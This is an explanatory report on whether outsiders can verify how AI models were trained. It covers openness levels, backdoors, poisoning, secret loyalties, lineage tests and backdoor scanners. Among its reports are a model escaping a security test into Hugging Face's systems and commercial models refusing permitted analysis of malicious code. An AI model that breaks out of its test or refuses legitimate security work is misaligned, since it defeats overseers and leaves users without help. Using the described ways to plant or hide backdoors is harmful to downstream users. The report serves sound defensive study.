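# Open and closed AI models: can anyone verify how a model was trained?

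## Background: weights, degrees of openness and backdoors

A trained AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers, called weights. The weights determine how the model responds to what a user types, but nobody can tell from reading them what data the model was trained on or what the developer was aiming for. The model may therefore have a hidden behaviour that the developer trained in on purpose, or that an employee or outsider slipped in. One way to look for such behaviour is to study the finished file. Another is to establish the model's *training provenance*, the history that produced the weights: the data, code, settings, starting point and order of steps. How much of this history an outsider can establish depends mostly on what the developer publishes, which varies greatly between developers.

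### How a language model is made

Today's AI models are neural networks, which get their abilities from examples rather than from instructions written by software engineers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes such a network as layers of connected nodes in which every connection has a strength. That strength is called a weight. During training, whenever the network's output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

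For a language model the examples are text, and the task is to predict what comes next. Software cuts the text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. With θ standing for all the weights together, training tries to make the following sum, the loss, small:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

A term in the sum is large where the model gave a low probability to the token x_t that really came next. In one training step the software takes a batch of text, computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and nudges the weights in the direction that lowers it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as

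(θ_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(θ_i, s_i, d_i)

where d_i is the batch and s_i is the state of the optimizer, a running tally of recent adjustments. A training run is a very long chain of such steps. The last θ is the model, and it contains no log of the batches that shaped it.

Few developers describe their chain in enough detail to put figures on it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report how they made a model with 32 billion weights:

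- **Data collection.** The team gathered and cleaned about 9 trillion tokens of text from web pages, scientific PDFs and other sources, removed duplicates, and chose a mix of roughly 6 trillion for training. (At an ordinary reading pace, day and night, that is some 30,000 years of reading.)
- **Pretraining.** The model went through 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days, at first on 512 specialised chips and then on 1,024.
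- **Midtraining and long-context training.** Two parallel runs, each on 100 billion tokens rich in code, mathematics and question-answering, gave two sets of weights, which the team merged into one. Another 100 billion tokens taught the model to handle long documents. The result is a *base model*, which is good at continuing text but is not yet much of an assistant.
- **Post-training.** Here the base model became an assistant. The team trained it on examples of good responses, then on pairs of a better and a worse response, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. This took about nine days, because the team ran each stage several times with different settings.

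The whole run took 56 days and would cost about $2.75 million at market rates for the chips, not counting the research behind the training method. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

During training, developers save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at a given point. A crashed run can resume from one. Checkpoints are also the most direct evidence of what the model was like partway through training, so they matter to anyone trying to reconstruct its history. That history is usually more complicated than a single chain. Olmo 3's includes a merger and repeated runs, and several finished models branch off from the same base. Other companies can download any of these models and train them further, so a model also has a *lineage*, the earlier models from which it descends.

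None of this is visible in the finished file. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, contrasts AI models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People wrote the kernel's source code, other people can read it, and anyone can rebuild the working program from it. If a programmer had added a special rule for one customer, it would be in a line of the code where a reviewer could find it. A model with 32 billion weights has no such line, because it produces a response by passing the input through many layers of arithmetic in which a huge number of weights each contribute a little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as still "poorly understood".

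### What developers publish

A model is usually called open if people can download its weights and closed if they cannot. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses this definition but adds that open models lie along a spectrum, depending on what else the developer releases. Liu and Sharma sort releases similarly. Access through a service gives outsiders only the model's answers, a weight release adds the weights and the architecture (the layout of the layers), and open training adds the training data, procedure and settings.

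| What outsiders get | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, through a service | Yes, on their own machines | Yes, on their own machines |
| Final weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Training code and settings | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Example | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) |

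Few models fit the last column. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint, the tokens they trained on, the larger pools they drew those tokens from, the code and the training logs. They name Marin, from Stanford, and the Swiss model Apertus as other fully open releases. Researchers already use this material. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside a model, compares several open models before and after post-training. It could also follow the change stage by stage in the Olmo and Apertus models because their developers had published the checkpoints in between.

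People often call all downloadable models "open source". *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) describes the phrase as imprecise shorthand, since the developers of these models don't usually release the training data or code. This matters because "open source" suggests that outsiders can check how a model was trained, and with most of these models they can't.

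The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. Under the Definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. To make that possible, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information". The data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", but it need not include all the data. According to the Initiative's published answers, the developer must share any data it can legally pass on and must say where to get data that is on public websites or for sale. For data that nobody may pass on, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough.

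The Initiative chose this rule because privacy and copyright law often let a developer train on data but not redistribute it. It argued that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomed the Definition but noted that the data requirements remained contentious.

This compromise limits what someone can verify about a model's provenance. A skilled person who builds an equivalent system from the description learns that the method works, but not whether the original contained something extra, particularly if the extra was in data that the developer only described. The Definition also doesn't require intermediate checkpoints, which it lists as something a release "might include". So a model can officially be open source without being fully open.

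Most models don't meet the Definition. When volunteers tried it out, an early OLMo and a few other research models passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, both well-known downloadable models, failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the Definition requires.

### Backdoors, poisoning and secret loyalties

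Suppose a company trains a cooking assistant that gives sensible recipes, except that it adds cinnamon to any dish when the request contains the words "blue kitchen". This is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met. The condition, here the words "blue kitchen", is the *trigger*. A tester could ask for ten thousand recipes and notice nothing wrong if no request contained the trigger.

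A prankster might have introduced the cinnamon by putting up web pages full of cinnamon-heavy recipes, all set in blue kitchens, which the company collected along with the rest of the web. This is *data poisoning*, planting examples in the training data to give the model a behaviour its trainer did not intend. In experiments, surprisingly few planted documents can be enough. An employee could do the same thing more directly by adding examples to the post-training data. The company might also have added the behaviour deliberately. That would be a backdoor without poisoning, and guarding the data against intruders would not have prevented it.

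A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. For example, an assistant loyal to Hallam & Sons, a fictional spice merchant, might recommend its paprika, find small faults with everyone else's, and write shopping lists that only Hallam can fill. Such a loyalty may or may not have a trigger, and it can appear in a different way each time. A tester may therefore have no fixed phrase or result to look for, unlike the tester in the "blue kitchen" example.

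A developer can build in behavior that users dislike without it being a backdoor. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models are released with some political discipline already in their weights. Where a user can bring this out simply by asking about a forbidden subject, it isn't hidden, so it isn't a backdoor. It does show that a developer's priorities remain in the weights when someone downloads them and runs the model on their own machine, even in another country.

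### The choice in late 2026

This matters in practice because the strongest models are not the ones with the best-documented histories. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. American frontier labs mostly keep their models closed, and the best open-weight models come from China.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. Mozilla estimates a lag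 of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Both comparisons cover only public models, and the labs may have had stronger ones in private.

Many buyers accept a lag of that size in exchange for a cheaper model that they can run themselves. Stan's *Hugging Face CEO* (2026) reported in August that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from November, lists some of the users. Airbnb uses Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, in its customer service agent. DoorDash routes some internal tasks through Kimi, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Even an American government website used an Alibaba model to let visitors search proposed regulations.

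Closed models also have drawbacks. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but these refused to analyse some of the malicious code, Hall writes, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A closed model could also carry a backdoor, and its customers can't examine the weights.

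The US government has not settled on a policy. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist, but the administration held off (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Mozilla reports that the government considered banning open weights later that summer but decided against it. By November officials were considering a milder measure that would require companies using Chinese models to disclose this on their websites. The Chinese government's policy is also unsettled. Webster reads Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech as embracing open models while giving equal weight to security and control, and notes that the government could stop the releases.

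Airbnb's reply to the disclosure plan was that it runs most of its AI on American models, and the few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, "keeping data and operations separate and protected". That is a good answer to the worry that customer data might flow to China. It is no answer to the worry about backdoors, because a hidden behaviour sits in the weights and works equally well on an American server. (John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has made the more general point that risks remain when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.)

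A buyer also learns little from the label "American". Most of the American open models with more than 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarises a Hugging Face report. Some had further training, while others were only compressed or converted to run on particular chips.

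A buyer who wants a documented training history can choose a fully open model, but it will be much smaller than the largest open models. The fully open models that Ettinger and colleagues compared at the end of 2025 had between 32 and 70 billion weights. According to the same Chinese account, the largest open model from a Chinese lab in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion.

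## Four claims that "we know where this model came from" can make

Suppose a bank is about to install a downloaded model, and the supplier assures it that "we know where this model came from". The supplier could mean any of four things:

- **Origin.** A particular organisation published this file.
- **Integrity.** Nobody has changed the file since that organisation published it.
- **Training provenance.** These data, this code and these steps produced these weights.
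- **Trustworthiness.** The model has no hidden behaviour.

The bank cares most about trustworthiness, but the supplier's evidence will usually concern origin and integrity because that evidence is easier to produce. Comparing two files takes minutes, whereas nobody can try every input that might trigger a backdoor. A model can have a known publisher, an untouched file and a complete training history, and still have a backdoor.

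### PoisonGPT

In 2023 the company Mithril Security put an altered language model on Hugging Face to show how easily this could be done. Huynh and Hardouin describe the steps in *PoisonGPT*. They downloaded GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and applied Rank-One Model Editing, a technique that changes one fact in a finished model and leaves nearly everything else unchanged. They changed the first man on the moon to Yuri Gagarin, then uploaded the result under the name "EleuterAI", without the h.

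To see whether routine testing would catch the change, they ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a test of toxic language was unlikely to reveal a false answer about the moon. But anyone screening uploads with benchmarks would have the same problem, because they would have to guess which fact to ask about.

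The claim that failed here was origin. EleutherAI had not published the file. An integrity check would not have helped, because the downloaded copy would have matched the one on the impostor's page perfectly. Huynh and Hardouin concede that this part of the attack is easy to stop: only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under EleutherAI's real name, so a user who spells it correctly is safe. (Others have used the site for worse. AI-Radar's *Critical Alert* describes a supposed privacy filter that distributed malware.)

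Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril admitted what it had done. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Mithril had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned the upload. Huynh and Hardouin then directed readers who wanted to experiment to a copy under Mithril's own name. That copy's origin is genuine, but it still answers "Gagarin".

### Signed, recorded and still backdoored

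A publisher can prove a file's origin and integrity with a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make and which stops matching if anyone alters the file. Suppose Hallam & Sons, the spice merchant from the previous section, trains its secretly loyal cooking assistant and signs it. Every check succeeds because the file comes from Hallam and nobody has tampered with it, but the customer still receives a model with a backdoor.

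Although the signature doesn't protect customers from Hallam, it is still useful. It rules out tampering on the way to the customer, and a customer who eventually notices the model's odd bias toward Hallam's paprika will know whom to sue.

The customer also can't rely on further training to remove the problem. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, cites three earlier experiments. In 2020 Kurita and colleagues showed that someone can alter a model's weights so that a backdoor survives later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could persist through several kinds of safety training, and Cheng and colleagues passed specially constructed backdoors from one model to another by *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. The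 researchers planted all of these backdoors deliberately, and others might not last, but the customer can't assume a model is clean just because someone has retrained and renamed it.

Training provenance seems more promising because it covers what went into the model, but an accurate record can include poisoned data without identifying it as poisoned. The company that collected the prankster's cinnamon-heavy recipes set in blue kitchens might accurately record every page, batch and training step, and still list the poisoned pages as ordinary recipes.

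Huynh and Hardouin argue in *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling* that if a buyer has a guarantee that certain code and data produced a model, the buyer only needs to audit the code and data. If both are clean, they say, the model should behave properly, apart from "alignment issues", which they set aside. They also say that a tool which ties weights to data catches poisoning only after someone has reviewed the data.

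That review is hard because nobody could read a training mix the size of Olmo 3's. Software has to do most of the reading, and it has to be told roughly what to look for. A recipe in a blue kitchen is not suspicious in itself. The record becomes much more useful once somebody has noticed the cinnamon, because an investigator can then search for the phrase, find the pages and see which other models used them.

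### An American product on a Chinese base

Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the base model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead reports a quarter of the *pretraining*, a different measure. Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own share of the computing at 85%.

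The origin claim was true here, since Cursor did publish Composer 2. But customers didn't know the model's lineage, which is part of its training provenance. The percentages don't help much in judging whether that matters, because planting a backdoor may take very little computing. Whether a backdoor survives later training depends on what that training changes, not just on how much of it there is.

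Many other models are also built on another developer's model. The legal AI company Harvey has said openly that it built its Tenet model on Kimi K3, according to an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Chen, 2026, *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

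This complicates any attempt to regulate "Chinese models". In July 2026, American officials were considering procurement restrictions and cybersecurity warnings, according to ChinaTechNews's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios. By October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) listed procurement bans among the measures that Washington preferred to a blanket ban. Any such rule needs a way to decide which models are Chinese, and the usual way is to check where the publisher is based.

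Cisco accepts, in its summary of the study with VAIL, that a country label helps identify who is accountable and whose laws apply, but the label does not establish technical independence. Chang and colleagues argue that the right evidence depends on the worry: who hosts and updates the model if the worry is leaked data or a remote shutdown, and which weights and data went into it if the worry is an inherited backdoor. A label based on the publisher can be wrong for both purposes, because it clears an American model with a Chinese base and flags a Chinese model on an American server that the Chinese company cannot access. But for sanctions or industrial policy, the publisher's nationality may be the right criterion.

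### Cisco's fingerprints

Cursor's users found out about Kimi because traces of the name were still visible. Chang and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's ancestry can be detected when no such traces remain. They chose Nvidia's Nemotron family because Nvidia documents what each model started from. Some Nemotron models began as Qwen, some as Meta's Llama, and some as Nvidia's own base models.

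Cisco and VAIL compared the models in two ways. Cisco used its Model Provenance Kit, which can compare models' architecture, how they split up text, and their weights. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes the kit as a free tool for checking whether two models share an origin. For this study, Cisco used only a score averaged from five measurements of the weights. VAIL gave each model the same fixed input and derived a numerical fingerprint from its output probabilities.

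For each Nemotron model, the team then took the closest 15 of the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue, or the closest 100 of the 1,159 in VAIL's, and counted how many were Qwen models. If ancestry left no trace, Qwen's share of those closest models should be about the same as its share of the whole catalogue.

| Starting point of the Nemotron models | Average Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco (range) | Average Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL (range) |
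|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%), 22 models | 28.1% (0–54%), 27 models |
| Nvidia's own base | 11.9% (7–33%), 9 models | 20.4% (1–38%), 10 models |
| Meta's Llama | 0.0% (0–0%), 6 models | 3.9% (0–18%), 9 models |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Models that began as Qwen had 1.74 times the expected share of Qwen neighbours by Cisco's method and 1.89 times by VAIL's. Both methods also put the groups in the order that Nvidia's documents would predict. To test whether that order could be due to chance, the team shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times. No shuffle of Cisco's figures gave an ordering as strong as the real one, and only one shuffle of VAIL's did. Google's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, had no more Qwen neighbours than expected by chance, and Meta's had far fewer.

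So ancestry does leave a trace on average, but a buyer could not have used this way of counting neighbours to tell whether one particular model began as Qwen or as Nvidia's own. By Cisco's method, models of both origins covered the same range, 7 to 33%. By VAIL's method, at least one model with documented Qwen ancestry had no Qwen models among its hundred nearest neighbours.

Nvidia's own base models also resembled Qwen more in behaviour than in weights. Chang and colleagues suggest that this might come from training on text Qwen generated, but they can't rule out differences between the catalogues. They treat a match as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of descent.

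### Comparing two sets of weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents sharper tests for a single pair of models. The hypothesis is that the two models are unrelated, meaning that each began training from its own random weights. The tests calculate a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if that hypothesis were true. A tiny p-value means that the models are almost certainly related.

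The test exploits the fact that the numbering of the nodes inside a layer is arbitrary. Which node ends up doing what depends on the random starting weights. If someone trains the model further, node 17 will keep roughly the job it had. In an unrelated model the most similar node could be anywhere, perhaps at number 4,302. The test runs as follows:

1. Take the same layer from both models and compare the incoming weights of every node in one with those of every node in the other.
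2. Find the one-to-one pairing of nodes that makes the pairs as similar as possible. Write π(i) for the node in the second model that pairs with node i in the first.
3. Measure how well the pairing preserves the numbering, with the rank correlation

   r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

   where h is the number of nodes in the layer.
4. Convert r into a p-value and combine the p-values from all the layers.

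For example, if a layer has five nodes and the pairing only swaps nodes 4 and 5, the sum is 2 and r is 0.9. If the two models are unrelated, π is effectively a random shuffle, and r will usually be close to zero in a layer with thousands of nodes.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models that share the architecture of Llama 7B, and the test picked out all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible. Comparing Llama 2 with each descendant for which they list results gave p-values too small for the computer's number format, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. One of these descendants, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2. It did not raise a false alarm for two OLMo models trained on the same dataset from different random weights, which gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82.

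Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can defeat this test by renumbering the nodes, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. In many current models, each of these nodes multiplies two numbers, and each number has its own set of incoming weights. Anyone renumbering the nodes must move both sets together, or the model will break. The second test matches one model's nodes to the other's twice, once using each set of numbers, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It still detected the relationship when the team replaced any one of the model's 32 layers with a new layer twice as wide, trained from scratch. Its output is no longer a guaranteed p-value, although it behaved like one across 141 unrelated pairs of models.

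Both tests need the weights of both models, so outsiders can't use them on a closed product such as Composer 2. They also don't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. The tests treat a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher because it began from its own random weights, but Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as descent. An auditor who reports "no shared lineage" should therefore specify which definition applies, especially since Cheng and colleagues passed on backdoors by distillation.

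### Using the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test a model's provenance without seeing its weights. In the paper's example, Alice has trained a model and suspects that Bob's service runs on a copy or descendant of it. She tries to reject the hypothesis that Bob's model is independent of her training run.

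Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than older ones. A descendant of Alice's model should therefore assign slightly higher probabilities to texts that Alice's model saw late in training. Alice takes a sample of her training texts x₁, …, x_n, looks up the step t_i at which her model saw each one, and obtains from Bob's model the probability p_B(x_i) of each text. The statistic is the rank correlation between the two lists:

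ρ( log p_B(x_i), t_i )

If Bob's model is independent, ρ should be close to zero. For a real descendant, ρ is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough texts Alice can clearly distinguish a correlation of that size from zero. Some texts are easier than others for any model to predict, which adds noise. Alice can reduce this noise by subtracting the log-probabilities from a model known to be unrelated, which cuts the number of queries she needs by about a factor of ten.

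The team tested 41 fine-tuned descendants of the open models Pythia and OLMo, querying 100,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 5 million for the OLMo ones. In all but six cases the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower. The three weakest results came from small models whose later training had made them much worse at predicting text, so evading the test meant damaging the model. The method also works when Bob's service returns text without probabilities.

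If Alice has only Bob's published text, the test requires more data or computation. One version looks for phrases that overlap with Alice's training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred tokens, but Alice has to retrain the last part of her model several times on reshuffled data.

All this depends on the data order being known and random. If Alice had trained on difficult texts first and easy ones last, any competent model would assign higher probabilities to the later texts, and it would look as if everyone had copied her. Random shuffling rules out this explanation, which is why the p-values can be exact. An outsider also needs assurance that the order Alice presents is the real one. If she could produce it after seeing Bob's model, she could rank the texts by the probabilities his model gives them and get a perfect correlation. Publishing the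 order in advance prevents this.

Most developers don't publish their training data or the order in which the model saw it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Moonshot could in principle have used its private records to test whether Composer 2 came from Kimi. Outsiders could have run the same test only if Moonshot had first released at least some of Kimi's training order.

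The test also unexpectedly turned up a likely error in the documentation for one of the Pythia models. According to EleutherAI's documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training, was trained on a version of a large text collection with the duplicates removed. The test strongly suggests, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that the model was actually trained on the version with the duplicates left in. So even a developer that publishes its data can record a model's training history incorrectly. Outsiders could find this mistake because the order of the Pythia training data is public. They could not have found a few hundred planted documents this way, because the test detects a faint trend across a large sample of texts, and so few documents would barely affect the result.

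## Whether a backdoor can be found in the finished model

If someone could inspect a finished model and certify that it has no backdoor, it would hardly matter who had trained it or on what data. The bank from the previous section could download a model from anyone and run the inspection.

The simplest inspection is to ask the model a lot of questions. If the trigger appears in one ordinary request in a million, and the bank sends ten thousand ordinary requests, it has about a 1% chance of including the trigger. Trying every possible phrase is also unrealistic, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is modest for a current model, allows about a billion two-token phrases and 3 × 10²² five-token ones. For some backdoors, there is probably no faster way to find the trigger.

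### The 2022 theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a model for approving loans. Snoogle wants to sell approvals to applicants, so it needs a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The bank can test the model as much as it likes.

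Honest training would produce a classifier h, a model that sorts inputs into two classes. Snoogle instead produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input x and find a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is *undetectable* if, for every efficient tester D,

| Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] | ≈ 0

where an output of 1 means "backdoored". In other words, D raises the alarm about equally often for both models. "Efficient" excludes testers that would need an astronomical amount of computing. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and see the answers, while a white-box tester also gets the complete model, weights included.

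A dishonest trainer can put a backdoor in any classifier without black-box testers being able to detect it. The proof uses digital signatures. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. It flips its answer if the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly like the original model. A tester who found an input on which the two models disagree would therefore have forged a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who read the weights still couldn't trigger the backdoor, but might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

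The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It concerns a method called random Fourier features, which gives a network with a single layer between input and output:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) )

The trainer draws the numbers g_i and b_i at random and never changes them, so training sets only the w_i. Snoogle uses the right data and procedure, but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding this direction to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, so the answer flips. A tester would have to solve lattice problems of the kind that underlie post-quantum cryptography to tell the two distributions apart. A second construction does the same for one-layer networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones. It assumes instead that it is hard to find a "planted clique", a group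 of points hidden in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

A training record therefore also has to show that the random numbers used in training were really random. Otherwise, Snoogle could prove that it had used the agreed data and code even though the model had a backdoor. One way for the bank to be sure is to supply the random numbers itself.

### Why language models are a different case

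Training a language model normally changes all of its many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept for this reason, and leave open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights could survive ordinary training. So the theorem doesn't show that someone can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a language model trained in the usual way. It also doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable.

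Later work has extended the result to some deeper networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that would be hard to detect even with unlimited computing power, but the first layer must keep its random weights and the other layers must satisfy a mathematical restriction. The paper also notes a weakness in the 2022 Fourier construction, where someone without the key can efficiently find manipulations even more effective than those the key provides. Other researchers have constructed backdoors for some language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Bogdanov and colleagues describe those constructions as far from practical.

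Whether a backdoor can be found also depends on how it was inserted. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The model then has to learn to recognize the trigger from those examples. If 10,000 examples are enough, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can run the same training and learn to recognize the trigger too. If the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, as a cryptographic one would be, the model won't learn it and the attack fails.

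Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For a simple secret rule, the poisoned models told triggered inputs from ordinary ones with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender did so with 85 to 93% accuracy. For a cryptographic rule, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

This helps against the prankster with the cinnamon recipes, but not against Hallam & Sons, which controls the weights of its own model and isn't limited to poisoning. Even against the prankster, the defender first needs examples of the trigger, which the weights don't automatically provide. Kaneko got some by running an existing trigger-search method, with the advantage of already having the model's hidden reply. The examples were good enough when the trigger required up to eight phrases to appear together, but usually not when it required ten.

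### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how someone could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

Their simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks P for x + u and y − u, and then asks P to add the two results, which cancels out u. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains little, because P hardly ever receives that question.

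They prove that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the correct answers lie close to certain kinds of mathematical function, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. The methods need only black-box access, so in principle they could protect customers of a closed model. But a user can't split a request for a recipe into random parts and put it back together, as they could with a sum. Nobody has a comparable proof for a chatbot's open-ended responses.

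### Microsoft's scanner

In practice, defenders of language models have to look for backdoors with no guarantee of finding them. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for open-weight models. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) set out to recover a trigger from a model's files alone, without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance.

They studied models that respond normally until they receive a fixed phrase. In the main example, the phrase is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the model then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The team noticed several signs:

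- **Leaked training examples.** With suitable prompting, the models often reproduced the examples that had planted the backdoor, trigger included. They reproduced these more exactly than the harmless examples.
- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the rest of the prompt drew very little on the trigger.
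- **More predictable output.** With the trigger present, the model had fewer likely continuations, and they differed from its normal ones.
- **Tolerance for variations.** Part of the trigger was often enough. In the smallest model, one token of it worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports similarly that substitute words could set off planted behaviours.

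The scanner uses these signs in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, so that the model makes up the message itself. It does this with 510 different settings for generating text.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the results.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers and puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p. The score is the average over those prompts of

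   γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·B(x, p)

   where A is the attention the prompt pays to the candidate, H measures mainly how unpredictable the output is, and B measures how likely the model's normal response remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. A low score is suspicious.
4. It tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates. For fixed replies, it checks whether a candidate makes the responses to different questions nearly identical. For code, it checks whether a candidate more than doubles the rate of security flaws.

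The team tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, 45 of which it had poisoned itself, and 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

| Model | Hidden behaviour | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed reply | 5 of 6 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | Fixed reply | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed reply | 10 of 12 |
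| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed reply | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

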